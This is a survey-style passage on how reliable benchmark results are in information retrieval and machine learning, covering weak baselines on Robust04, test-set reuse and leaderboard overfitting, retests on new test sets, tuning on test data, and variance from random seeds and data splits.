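For *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues searched for every paper from 2005 to 2018 with results on Robust04. They found 109 with usable scores, 18 of them on neural methods. From each, they took the new method's best score and the best baseline score.

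| | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median title-only TREC run (0.258) | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below that median | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below BM25 with RM3, untuned | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |
| Best result above the top TREC run (0.333) | 6 (5.5%) | 0 |

Scores again showed no upward trend. The highest, 0.369, came from a 2009 paper on merging the rankings of several systems. The best neural score among the 18 papers was 0.328. A third of the 109 papers used a baseline worse than the median system of 2004. Some papers had aims other than beating the record, such as speed, but that can't account for so many weak baselines.

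To find out whether neural gains survive on a strong baseline, Yang and colleagues took five neural models from a public toolkit and had each rerank the results of a tuned BM25 with RM3. The final score of a document was a weighted average,

score = α × neural score + (1 − α) × RM3 score

with α chosen on separate validation topics. In one of their two set-ups the baseline had an average precision of 0.303. Four of the models changed this by between −0.004 and +0.002, and none of these differences was significant. The fifth, DRMM, raised it to 0.315, and the gain remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In its original paper, DRMM had gained 0.024 over a plain BM25. On the strong baseline it gained 0.012, about half as much.

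The test covered only one toolkit's versions of five models, which learned to rank from the TREC judgments alone. Yang and colleagues suggested that this might be too little training data for models designed to match queries and documents by meaning. DRMM depends more on exact word matches. Commercial search engines can train on the clicks of millions of users, so the result is weak evidence about neural ranking in general.

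### Pretrained models and the end of the plateau

Gains over a strong baseline were possible even without neural networks. *The Simplest Thing That Can Possibly Work* (2019) describes training an ordinary text classifier on documents from a first search, with guessed relevance labels, and combining the classifier's scores with the original ones. On four news collections, this significantly improved both plain BM25 and BM25 with RM3.

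The larger change came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google had already trained it on a large amount of general text, so it depended much less on the small number of TREC judgments when learning to rank documents. But news articles were often too long for BERT, and the judgments applied to whole articles rather than to the passages that answered the query. In *Cross-Domain Modeling of Sentence-Level Evidence for Document Retrieval*, Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Yang and colleagues addressed both problems by training BERT on shorter texts from other domains where judgments of passages existed. Their system then scored each article sentence by sentence and combined the results. This relatively simple method reached the state of the art on three standard test collections.

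Lin also co-wrote that paper. In *The neural hype, justified!*, published in the December 2019 issue of *SIGIR Forum*, a year after his complaint, he wrote that he had come to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs" because of the exciting progress of the previous months. Even so, the improved scores in the two papers he had criticised were still no better than those of a well-tuned older method, and four of the five models in the reruns still added nothing significant to such a method. Pretrained models ended the stagnation by bringing in knowledge of language that the earlier models could not learn from a few hundred topics.

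## Whether reusing a test set inflates scores: theory from 2015, tests to 2026

Besides weak baselines, years of reusing the same public test sets may have inflated scores. In theory, this can add tens of points. Tests since 2019 have mostly found far smaller effects, though a few points are enough to change a ranking if only some groups tune on the test set.

### The worst case for fixed and adaptive choices

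Suppose k systems exist before anyone draws a test set of n examples. Each system's accuracy on the test set differs a little from its true accuracy, which is what it would reach on an unlimited supply of similar examples. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one system's score is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large:

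P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin that holds for all k scores at once with 95% probability. For 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.4 points for one system, 2.3 points for 1,000 systems and 3.0 points for a million. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k. Theorists usually omit the constants and write the worst error as √(ln k / n), which is about 0.03, or 3 points, for 1,000 systems.

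This calculation no longer holds once developers choose systems based on earlier test scores. The worst error can then grow like √(k/n), as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. For the same 1,000 systems and 10,000 examples, √(k/n) is about 0.32, or 32 points. Bringing it back to 0.03 would take about 1.1 million test examples.

### A high score from random guesses

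Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a strategy that reaches this faster rate of growth without any skill at the task. The test consists of n yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. A participant can submit a list of answers and see its score, as often as they like. They then take these steps:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

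With 10,000 questions and 1,000 lists, the scores cluster around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the luckiest list scores about 51.6%. The 500 or so lists that the participant keeps average only 50.4%. But their mistakes fall on different questions, so their majority vote is right on about 57% of the questions, more than any single list. Reversing every answer in the rejected lists and adding those lists to the vote raises the score to about 60%. On new questions, the same participant would still be right only half the time, because the scores gave information only about the answers to this test, not about the task.

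Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on a competition with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. They used the scoring method of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions and reports scores to five decimal places. The final submission's public score was far better than its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels, which stayed close to 50%. The attacker doesn't need to know which labels count. Rounding scores does little to prevent the attack, which still works in theory when reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 points for n = 4,000 labels. Papers in natural language processing often report F1 to a tenth of a point or finer.

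### The reusable holdout

An ordinary-looking analysis can have the same result as submitting random answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples. Each example has 10,000 random numbers as features and a label decided by a coin toss. The analyst looks for features that correlate with the label in the training set and, as a precaution, keeps only those that correlate in the same direction in the test set. She then builds a classifier in which the 500 strongest features vote.

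The classifier's accuracy is over 63% on both sets, although no classifier can be expected to do better than 50% on coin tosses. The error arose because the analyst, as a precaution, used the test set to choose the features and then used it again to score the result. Cross-validation, which averages over several ways of splitting the data, would not have helped, because she would still have used the same data for both steps.

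Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the test set. She can use the training set freely. When she wants to check a figure, such as a classifier's accuracy, the program computes it on both sets and compares the two values:

- If they differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the figure holds up.
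- If they differ by more, it returns the test value with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that no answer depends much on any single test example. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with n, the number of test examples, as long as the number of failed checks grows more slowly than n².

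In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false result. In a second simulation, 20 of the 10,000 features had a real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout. The drawback is that with the threshold at 0.04, the reported accuracy could be off by up to four points, far more than a typical published gain.

### The Ladder leaderboard

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, a leaderboard that reveals less information. It shows a participant's new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. It also rounds new scores to a multiple of the margin. Suppose the margin is half a point and a team's best score is 90.0. The leaderboard shows 90.0 for submissions that score 89.8, 90.3 or 90.4, and 90.5 for one that scores 90.7.

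Their proof relies on the fact that a participant can learn little from these replies. If the margin is η and scores run from 0 to 1, a score can improve by η only about 1/η times. A short list of the improvements therefore records all the feedback, no matter how many submissions failed to improve the score. This limits how many different systems the feedback could have led to, so the calculation for fixed systems can cover all of them at once. With a well-chosen margin, the error grows no faster than the cube root of ln(kn)/n. Leaving out constants, that is about 0.12 for 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, and only 0.13 for a million submissions. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(ln k / n).

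A good margin is hard to choose in advance, so they added a version that sets it automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle competition on photo quality under this rule. The ranking hardly changed, and in the final top ten only the sixth and eighth entries swapped places. Such small differences meant little anyway, since only two of the nine submissions just behind the leader in the public ranking differed significantly from it on separate data after a correction for multiple comparisons.

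The basic Ladder assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives how much test data the Ladder needs when a participant has several accounts, an amount that grows in proportion to their number. Research groups that read each other's papers resemble one participant with many accounts. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter variant for this case, with a separate Ladder for each place in the ranking.

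They also suggest that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without intending to. If people use the test set only to check whether a new system is well above the previous best, the feedback they act on is limited in the same way. But this protection depends on how large a margin they require. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 submissions and a margin of 0.2 points, Blum and Hardt's theorem allows an error of about 60 points, so it guarantees nothing for a field that accepts gains of 0.2 points as new records. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a field actually overfits.

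### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues looked for adaptive overfitting on two image datasets that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. Systems sort small pictures into ten classes in CIFAR-10 and photographs into 1,000 classes in ImageNet. The team repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. They drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger database behind CIFAR-10 and, for ImageNet, collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. People labeled the images under the original instructions. The team then ran dozens of published systems on the old and new sets. The table shows the accuracy of an early and a recent system on each dataset.

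| System | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, best system | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best system | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every system scored lower on the new images. But the newer systems, which adaptive overfitting should have affected most, dropped the least, and the ranking stayed almost the same. In a straight-line fit across all systems, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, so the gains between systems were not inflated even though the absolute scores were too high.

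The slope of 1.7 makes the newer CIFAR-10 systems look somewhat better than they are. A system at 98.4% can gain at most 1.6 points on the old test set, so further progress shows up more clearly on a harder one. Measured by the share of the older method's errors that the best CIFAR-10 system eliminated, the gain was slightly smaller on the new set (83%) than on the old one (89%).

Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how harder images alone could produce this pattern. Each system has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of a right answer rises with the difference between skill and difficulty, which gives

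accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising μ lowers every system's accuracy but leaves their order unchanged, and it costs the least for systems close to 100%. They offer this as an illustration rather than a proven explanation.

They also showed how much the choice of images affects scores. At least ten people judged whether each candidate ImageNet photograph belonged to its class. From this pool, the team built three test sets, all with correct labels, that differed in how many people had to agree. On the set with the highest agreement, 93% on average, systems scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. They scored 3.2 points lower on the set with 85% agreement and 11.8 points lower on the set with 73%, which is the one in the table above. Agreement on the original images was 71%, so agreement alone would predict no drop on the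 73% set. Something else must also have made the new images harder, but the team could not identify it.

The experiment does not rule out one form of overfitting. If reusing the test set had raised every system's score by the same amount, the ranking and the gains would be the same as those observed. Distinguishing this constant effect from the effect of harder images requires two test sets drawn at random from a single pool.

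### Kaggle competitions and SQuAD

Kaggle competitions come close to this design. Kaggle splits the test data into a public part, on which participants see their scores throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking after the competition ends. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in more than a hundred competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though many participants had submitted repeatedly.

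In the photo quality competition that Blum and Hardt replayed, the leading submissions did slightly worse on the 3,600 public examples than on the 8,400 private ones. Random splits of the private data produced differences of similar size, so the public examples were probably a little harder by chance.

Competitors who overfit to the public score lose places when the private score comes out. Researchers publishing papers lack this reason to be careful, because most published systems never face a second test. Competitions also last for months rather than decades.

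For language, the closest test is a retest of systems for SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. A SQuAD system answers a question by selecting a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage, and F1 measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets and ran a broad range of existing systems on them. Results on the new Wikipedia set showed no evidence of adaptive overfitting, even after several years of heavy reuse of the original test set. On the other three sets, which used different kinds of text, average F1 fell by 3.8 points for *New York Times* articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon product reviews.

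The SQuAD scores held up on new text of the same kind, so tuning and luck had added little to them, but they overstated how well the systems would do on other kinds of text. The organisers kept the test answers secret and scored submissions themselves, so developers had much less access to the test set than they do in most of information extraction.

### Why reuse did so little damage

The majority-vote attack works because random lists make their mistakes on different questions. Mania and colleagues argue that it would work less well with real systems, which make many of the same mistakes because their developers use similar methods and the same training data.

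They measured this for 66 ImageNet systems by counting how often two systems are both right or both wrong on an image. If two systems have error rates μ₁ and μ₂ and make their mistakes independently, the expected share is

μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

If two systems each had the average accuracy of 75.6% and made mistakes independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 63% of the images. Over all 2,145 pairs, independent mistakes would have produced an average agreement of 62%, but the actual average was 85%. All 66 systems were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

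When a test set happens to contain many easy images, the scores of similar systems rise together. The difference between two scores depends only on the images that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, and similar systems have fewer of these. Mania and colleagues found an average agreement of 97.5% among 20 CIFAR-10 systems from an automated search, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. On a test set of 10,000 images, two such systems differ on about 250, so the gap between their scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. If their mistakes were independent, they would differ on about 620 images, and the standard deviation would be 0.25 points.

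Similarity between systems also lets researchers reuse a test set more times. For the 50,000 images used to score ImageNet systems, the standard calculation guarantees with 95% probability that about 257,000 fixed systems will all score within one point of their true accuracy. Accounting for the measured similarity raises that number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if we also assume that some images are easy for every system and that mistakes on the rest are independent, though Mania and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not hold exactly.

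These figures are for systems chosen in advance. For adaptive choices, similarity helps in theory only if all the systems the feedback might have led to also resemble each other, which is hard to check. Mania and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left open whether other tasks show the same pattern. Similarity doesn't prevent real progress, since two systems that agree on 85% of the images can still differ by up to 15 points in accuracy.

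Other explanations may also hold. Mania and colleagues cite evidence that having more classes makes overfitting harder, and theoretical results suggesting that overfitting is less of a risk when analysts make little use of much older scores. Recht and colleagues add that researchers can only test the models their training methods produce. A neural network's weights can be set in an enormous number of ways, but standard training reaches few of them, and few of those would happen to fit the test set much better than they fit new data.

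### Tuning 36,000 models on the test set

All of these studies examined existing systems whose developers had used the test set in unknown ways. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) instead tuned systems on the test set deliberately and measured the effect. Researchers often tune and report results on the same data because some benchmarks withhold their official test labels. For example, the developers of the language model RoBERTa chose among trained versions by their scores on the validation set of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and reported results on the same set.

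In the experiment, Fregonara and colleagues compared eight kinds of network on each of five benchmarks. Two of these, CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, involve images or image-like signals. MNIST-1D is a small artificial dataset for controlled experiments. The other three benchmarks are GLUE tasks. In RTE a system decides whether one text follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. The networks for the GLUE tasks were pretrained language models such as BERT, with 12 to 142 million parameters.

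For each network they repeated the following procedure 30 times:

1. Draw new training, validation and test sets from the pooled data.
2. Pick 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step changes the network), the length of training and the random seed.
3. Train one model for each combination and score it on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Select the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compare the two on the test set.

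Five benchmarks, eight networks, 30 repetitions and 30 combinations required training 36,000 models. The gain from test-tuning can't be negative, because the test-tuned choice is the best of the 30 on the test set, so the informative results are the size of the gain and its effect on the ranking. The table gives the range of average gains across the eight networks, in points of accuracy. The last two columns show how many of the eight overtake a rival on average scores, compared with the ranking when all are tuned on validation data.

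| Benchmark | Examples in the pool | Gain from test-tuning | Overtake if only one is test-tuned | Overtake if all are test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 4,000 | 0.72–1.56 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.26–2.81 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 0.99–1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.20–0.85 | 4 | 1 |

The gains on the three language tasks range from 0.2 to 2.8 points, as large as many published improvements. Across all the datasets, gains are highest on RTE, the smallest, and lowest on CIFAR-10, by far the largest. This fits the theory, in which chance matters less as the test set grows. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, choosing by validation score and choosing by test score led to equally good models, nearly always because both led to the same one.

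A gain of this size can change a ranking when only one model is test-tuned. On RTE, BERT scores 67.9% with validation-tuning and ranks fifth, behind ALBERT at 68.4% and XLNet at 68.5%. With test-tuning, BERT reaches 69.6%. A paper that compared this figure with the validation-tuned scores of the other two would report an improvement over both, though BERT is no better than before. Across the five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 networks overtake at least one other network in this way.

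When all the networks are test-tuned, only two of the 40 move up in the rankings. One neighbouring pair swaps places on MRPC and another on CoLA, and in both cases the two networks were too close to tell apart. The top network stays the same on every benchmark. Test-tuning inflates all the scores by similar amounts, so the differences between them mostly remain.

Fregonara and colleagues also found that in 35 of the 40 cases, the average gain from test-tuning was smaller than the standard deviation of the validation-tuned score over the 30 repetitions. Gains this small can still bias a comparison, because test-tuning always helps the side that uses it, while random variation between runs can help either side.

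Another check used the new CIFAR-10 test set that Recht and colleagues collected. On those images, the test-tuned and validation-tuned models scored about the same, so the advantage of test-tuning did not carry over to new data. Fregonara and colleagues do not recommend test-tuning, but they argue that researchers who do it should say so openly, and that it is reasonable to compare test-tuned systems with each other.

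### One test-tuned model on 22 drug-property leaderboards

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, show how one-sided tuning can affect scores on leaderboards that researchers use. Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection of datasets for drug research, ranks models on 22 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic or how quickly the body clears it. The test answers are public. The team first built a model for each task, choosing its features and settings using only the training data. They then built a second version, choosing its features and settings using the test set.

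Compared with proper tuning, test-tuning raised the model's top-three finishes across the 22 leaderboards from two to ten, and its first places from one to five. It moved the model from 14th to first on a task about clearance by liver microsomes, and from 16th to second on one about liver injury. But both versions ranked 21st at predicting how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream, and on another task the test-tuned version ranked two places lower than the properly tuned one.

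The audit also found this problem in two existing entries by one developer. A wrong function call had reshuffled the data before tuning, so the validation set contained some of the test molecules. After the team corrected the call, one entry fell from first to third place and the other from second to eighth. Nothing suggests the error was deliberate, and readers could not have detected it from the published scores alone.

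Tuning on the test set probably does not explain which models lead these rankings overall. MapLight, which uses the same features for every task, was in the top three on 17 of the 22 leaderboards, more than the model deliberately tuned on the test set. Koleiev and colleagues closely reproduced most of MapLight's scores.

### One round of random search and years of feedback

The experiment by Fregonara and colleagues probably understates how much a research community can inflate scores on a test set over time. They drew all 30 combinations of settings at random, so no choice depended on an earlier score. In theory, the error grows slowly in this case, with the logarithm of the number of trials. They note that using earlier results to choose settings, including by hand, could produce larger gaps. The drug-property experiment did use earlier results, choosing features step by step and settings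 with an optimisation program. It produced some large jumps in rank, but its tasks and measures were different, so comparing the two experiments does not show how much the use of earlier results contributed.

In published research, feedback affects the choice of network and features as well as the settings. Fregonara and colleagues kept the eight networks fixed, so their experiment could not measure this kind of selection.

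They also gave every network the same 30 trials, whereas in a published comparison the new system may have had far more trials than its baseline. The new system then benefits more from tuning on the test set, even if both groups did so, and the comparison moves towards the one-sided case in which 18 of 40 networks overtook a rival. Some comparisons may be fully one-sided, as in relation extraction, where some groups tuned on the test set of the NYT10 dataset.

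The retests of ImageNet and SQuAD systems cover years of feedback and showed no sign that it had inflated the gains. But ImageNet consists of images, and SQuAD's test answers are secret, whereas test sets in information extraction are usually small and fully public. The most direct evidence about such test sets comes from retests of name finders developed on CoNLL-2003, whose test labels have been public for two decades.

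## Random seeds, data splits and gaps too small to trust, 2017 to 2021

The English test set of CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles for testing name finders, contains 5,648 names. A gain of 0.3 F1 points means about 17 more correct names. A better method can produce a gap of that size, but so can a different choice of test articles or a lucky training run.

### The sampling error of an F1 score

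Suppose a system would find 93% of the names in an unlimited supply of similar articles. If each name in the test set is an independent draw from that supply, the standard error of the system's recall is

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 5,648) = 0.0034

or 0.34 points. About 95% of such test sets would give a recall within 0.67 points of the true 93%. This formula treats every name as a weighted coin toss. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared it with the spread they observed when they repeatedly redrew the data for three classification tasks, and the two matched reasonably well.

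F1 also depends on precision. If precision is about 93% too, the standard error of F1 is about 0.24 points when errors in precision and recall are unrelated, and 0.34 when they rise and fall together. The names in an article are not independent, which makes the true standard error larger. A football report may mention one club ten times, and a system that gets the name wrong once will probably get it wrong every time. For F1, 0.34 points is therefore a reasonable approximation.

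When two equally good systems are tested on separate sets of articles, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.34 × √2, or 0.48 points. The error is usually smaller on a shared test set, because only the names that one system gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these names make up a share d of the total, the standard error is about √(d / 5,648). Two systems that made mistakes independently would differ on 13% of the names, which again gives 0.48 points. If they differed on only 4%, or 226 names, the standard error would be 0.27 points.

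McNemar's test uses only the disputed names. If neither system is better, each is equally likely to be right about any one of them. With 226 disputed names, one system has to be right about roughly 128 and the other about 98 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. That lead of 30 names equals 0.53 points of recall. McNemar's test applies to accuracy and similar counts. For F1, researchers can use approximate randomization, as the MUC organisers did, or the bootstrap, which randomly draws thousands of new test sets from the old one and recomputes the difference each time.

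### How far luck alone can raise the record

Selective publication can turn this kind of luck into a climbing record. After n equally good systems, the record is the highest of n random draws. It stays at or below a value v only if every draw does, so for independent draws

P(record ≤ v) = P(score ≤ v)ⁿ

The table gives the average height of the record, calculated with this formula for normally distributed scores, and the expected number of new records. The second system has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on.

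| Systems tried | Record above the true score, in standard errors | The same in points, at 0.34 per standard error | New records after the first system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 |

A thousand equally good systems would produce six or seven apparent improvements by chance, worth about one F1 point in total. The last 900 systems would add only a quarter of a point. For the record to rise two points by luck, groups would have to try hundreds of millions of systems. Chance can therefore explain several small gains on CoNLL-2003 but not a rise of many points.

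The table overstates the effect of luck because it assumes that the systems' errors are independent. Real systems make many of the same mistakes, and luck that raises every score, including the first, does not make the record climb; only the part of the error that differs between systems does. If any two systems disagree on 4% of the names, that part is about 0.19 points, and 1,000 systems raise the record by 0.6 points instead of 1.1.

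Random choices in training instead increase the spread, because they make some versions of a system better than others. Rerunning real systems on the same test set measures both effects together.

### The same name finder with different seeds

A random seed sets a neural network's starting weights and usually the order in which it sees the training examples. In 2016, two groups published similar networks for finding names. Lample and colleagues reported an F1 of 90.94 on CoNLL-2003. Ma and Hovy reported 91.21 and concluded that their system was significantly better. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, reran both groups' programs many times, changing only the seed.

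| System | Published F1 | Reruns | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

The reruns reversed the ranking. The system by Lample and colleagues had the higher median, and the two sets of scores differed significantly. Ma and Hovy's published score was higher than any of the 86 reruns. They may have published a lucky run, but small differences in software or data preparation can also change a score. With a standard deviation of 0.24 points, 1,000 equally good systems would raise the record by about 0.8 points by chance alone.

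Reimers and Gurevych also trained 1,830 network configurations across five tasks, each twice with different seeds. On CoNLL-2003 the median gap between the two runs was 0.38 points, and one pair in twenty differed by more than 1.08. The largest gap was on the ACE 2005 entity task, where one seed gave an F1 of 82.5 and the other 74.3.

Some comparisons were still informative after these reruns. The researchers tested two options for the network's last layer, one that labels each word separately and a conditional random field (CRF), which takes neighbouring labels into account. The CRF did better in 90.5% of 232 configurations for finding names, by a median of 0.66 points. A gain that appears under so many different settings is unlikely to be luck.

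### Significant differences between identical systems

A significance test does not solve the problem when each system is run only once. Reimers and Gurevych (2018) showed this in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* by comparing a system with itself. For each of seven tasks, they trained 100,000 copies of one network with different seeds, assigned half to "approach A" and half to "approach B", and ran bootstrap tests between the two sides. Since the approaches were identical, about 5% of comparisons should show a significant difference at the 5% level. On the English part of CoNLL-2003, 31% of comparisons between single runs did.

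When each side instead used its run with the best validation score out of 50, the difference was still statistically significant in 22% of comparisons.

The bootstrap worked correctly. It tests whether two trained networks would perform differently on more text of the same kind. Two networks trained by the same program often do, so a difference between networks is not enough to conclude that the method behind the better one is superior.

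Choosing a run by its validation score helps only a little because the validation set is also a finite sample. Suppose one run has a true score of 80 and another has a true score of 76, but by chance both score 78 on the validation set. They look equally good, yet the first might score 81 on the test set and the second 75. On CoNLL-2003, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was only 0.23.

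The table shows how large an F1 gap has to be to meet different standards. The first column of figures gives the gap that was typically significant under the bootstrap test. The other columns give the gap that was exceeded by chance in only 5% of comparisons between identical approaches.

| Task | Bootstrap threshold | Single runs | Best of 50 on validation data | Averages of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
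| CoNLL-2003, English names | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| ACE 2005, entities | 0.65 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 0.38 |
| ACE 2005, events | 1.97 | 4.32 | 3.73 | 1.39 |

A half-point gap between two single runs on CoNLL-2003 can pass a significance test and still easily be due to chance. The same is true even of a four-point gap on ACE 2005 events. When Reimers and Gurevych compared 25 runs of each approach and tested the whole set of scores, the false positive rate fell to about 5%. They recommend at least six runs, the minimum for one common test to reach the 5% level.

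Averaging over runs removes only the variation from training. Every run is tested on the same articles, so a gap of 0.3 points between two averages may be real on those 5,648 names and still disappear on another sample.

### Tuning budgets

A method also scores higher if its developers try more settings. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) propose reporting the expected best validation score among n randomly chosen settings, for every n up to the number tried. They calculate this from the scores they already have, using the same formula as for the climbing record, so it needs no further training.

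"Show Your Work" (2019) compared logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a neural network at sorting film reviews into five grades from negative to positive, using 50 random hyperparameter settings for each. With fewer than ten trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score, and with more, the neural network did. Researchers could therefore have honestly reported either model as better, depending on how many settings they tried.

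Dodge and colleagues also retuned four models from the paper that introduced SciTail, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest model needed about two trials to match its published score, while the paper's proposed model needed about 20. More trials raised all four models well above their published scores, and the leading model changed with the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues had to guess the range of settings because the original paper did not report how the models were tuned.

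In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) later proved that this estimate of the expected score is biased and tends to be too low. They derived an unbiased formula.

### Comparing the sources of variance

Bouthillier and colleagues compared several sources of random variation on five tasks, two of them from GLUE, changing one source at a time. They ran 200 versions of each source within training. Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variation. The random starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the training examples or the randomness in the hyperparameter search. The total variation was about as large as individual published improvements on these tasks.

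Researchers who repeat their experiments often change only the starting weights. In that case, all the runs share whatever luck came with the data and the settings, and averaging cannot remove it. If V is the variance of one run and ρ the correlation between runs, the variance of the average over k runs is

V / k + ((k − 1) / k) × ρ × V

If the correlation between runs is ρ = 0.5 and a single run has variance V, the average of 100 runs has a variance of 0.505V, slightly more than the 0.5V for two independent runs. In the experiments, when only the starting weights varied, the average was never more reliable than that of about two independent runs, however many runs the researchers did. Varying everything except the settings worked much better. That took 21 hours for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours when the researchers also repeated the search for settings each time.

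Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated different rules for declaring a new method better. One rule compared single runs and required a gap as large as the average published improvement. It accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of those that were clearly better. Averaging 50 runs with the same required gap cut false alarms to below 5% but missed about 90% of the real improvements. The researchers recommend estimating how often the new method beats the old one across paired runs, and accepting the new method if the confidence interval for that share lies entirely above 50% and reaches beyond 75%. This rule had a false alarm rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of real improvements.

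The test-tuning experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, which had the minimum number of runs for this approach, also shows how unstable a ranking from a single run can be. Even when all eight networks were tuned on validation data, the order of an average of seven of the 28 possible pairs differed between two runs on different random splits of MRPC. On CIFAR-10, a much larger dataset, the average was between two and three pairs.

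### The dispute over standard and random splits

Most research groups divide a dataset in the same way, known as its standard split. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) asked whether published rankings would hold under a different division. They reran six part-of-speech taggers from 2000 to 2018, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on. Each had been described as state of the art on the same *Wall Street Journal* articles.

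On the standard split, they closely reproduced the published scores and the published order, and every difference between taggers was significant. They then trained and tested the taggers again on each of 20 random splits. Four of the five steps from one record to the next were significant improvements on at least 19 of the 20 splits. The exception was the step from LAPOS, at 97.22% accuracy, to the Stanford tagger, at 97.35%, which was significant on only one split.

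Gorman and Bedrick concluded that this improvement was overfitted to the standard split. Their results on these articles are also consistent with the Stanford tagger having a very small real advantage, since it did worse than LAPOS on only two of the 20 splits and the correction for repeated testing made significance harder to reach. But on a partly overlapping set of articles with newly checked labels, the Stanford tagger did worse than LAPOS on 14 of 20 splits. In either case, most of the progress was real, since the doubtful step contributed 0.13 of the 1.28 points gained on the standard split from the oldest tagger to the newest.

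Shuffling individual sentences to make a random split can put sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets. This is probably why Gorman and Bedrick's scores were slightly higher on random splits than on the standard split. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set. Shuffling could spread those 15 occurrences across both sets.

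Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argued that random splits are too easy. For seven tasks, they compared scores on random splits with scores on new samples, such as headlines from a later year or news from another agency. They measured what share of a simple baseline's errors each system removed. Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. In one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the share fell from 81% on random splits to 45% on new text.

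Harder splits of the old data did not fully solve the problem. When the team tested only on sentences longer than any in the training data, the test was still easier than the new samples in five of the seven tasks. Splits that made the test data as different as possible from the training data were easier than the new samples in four.

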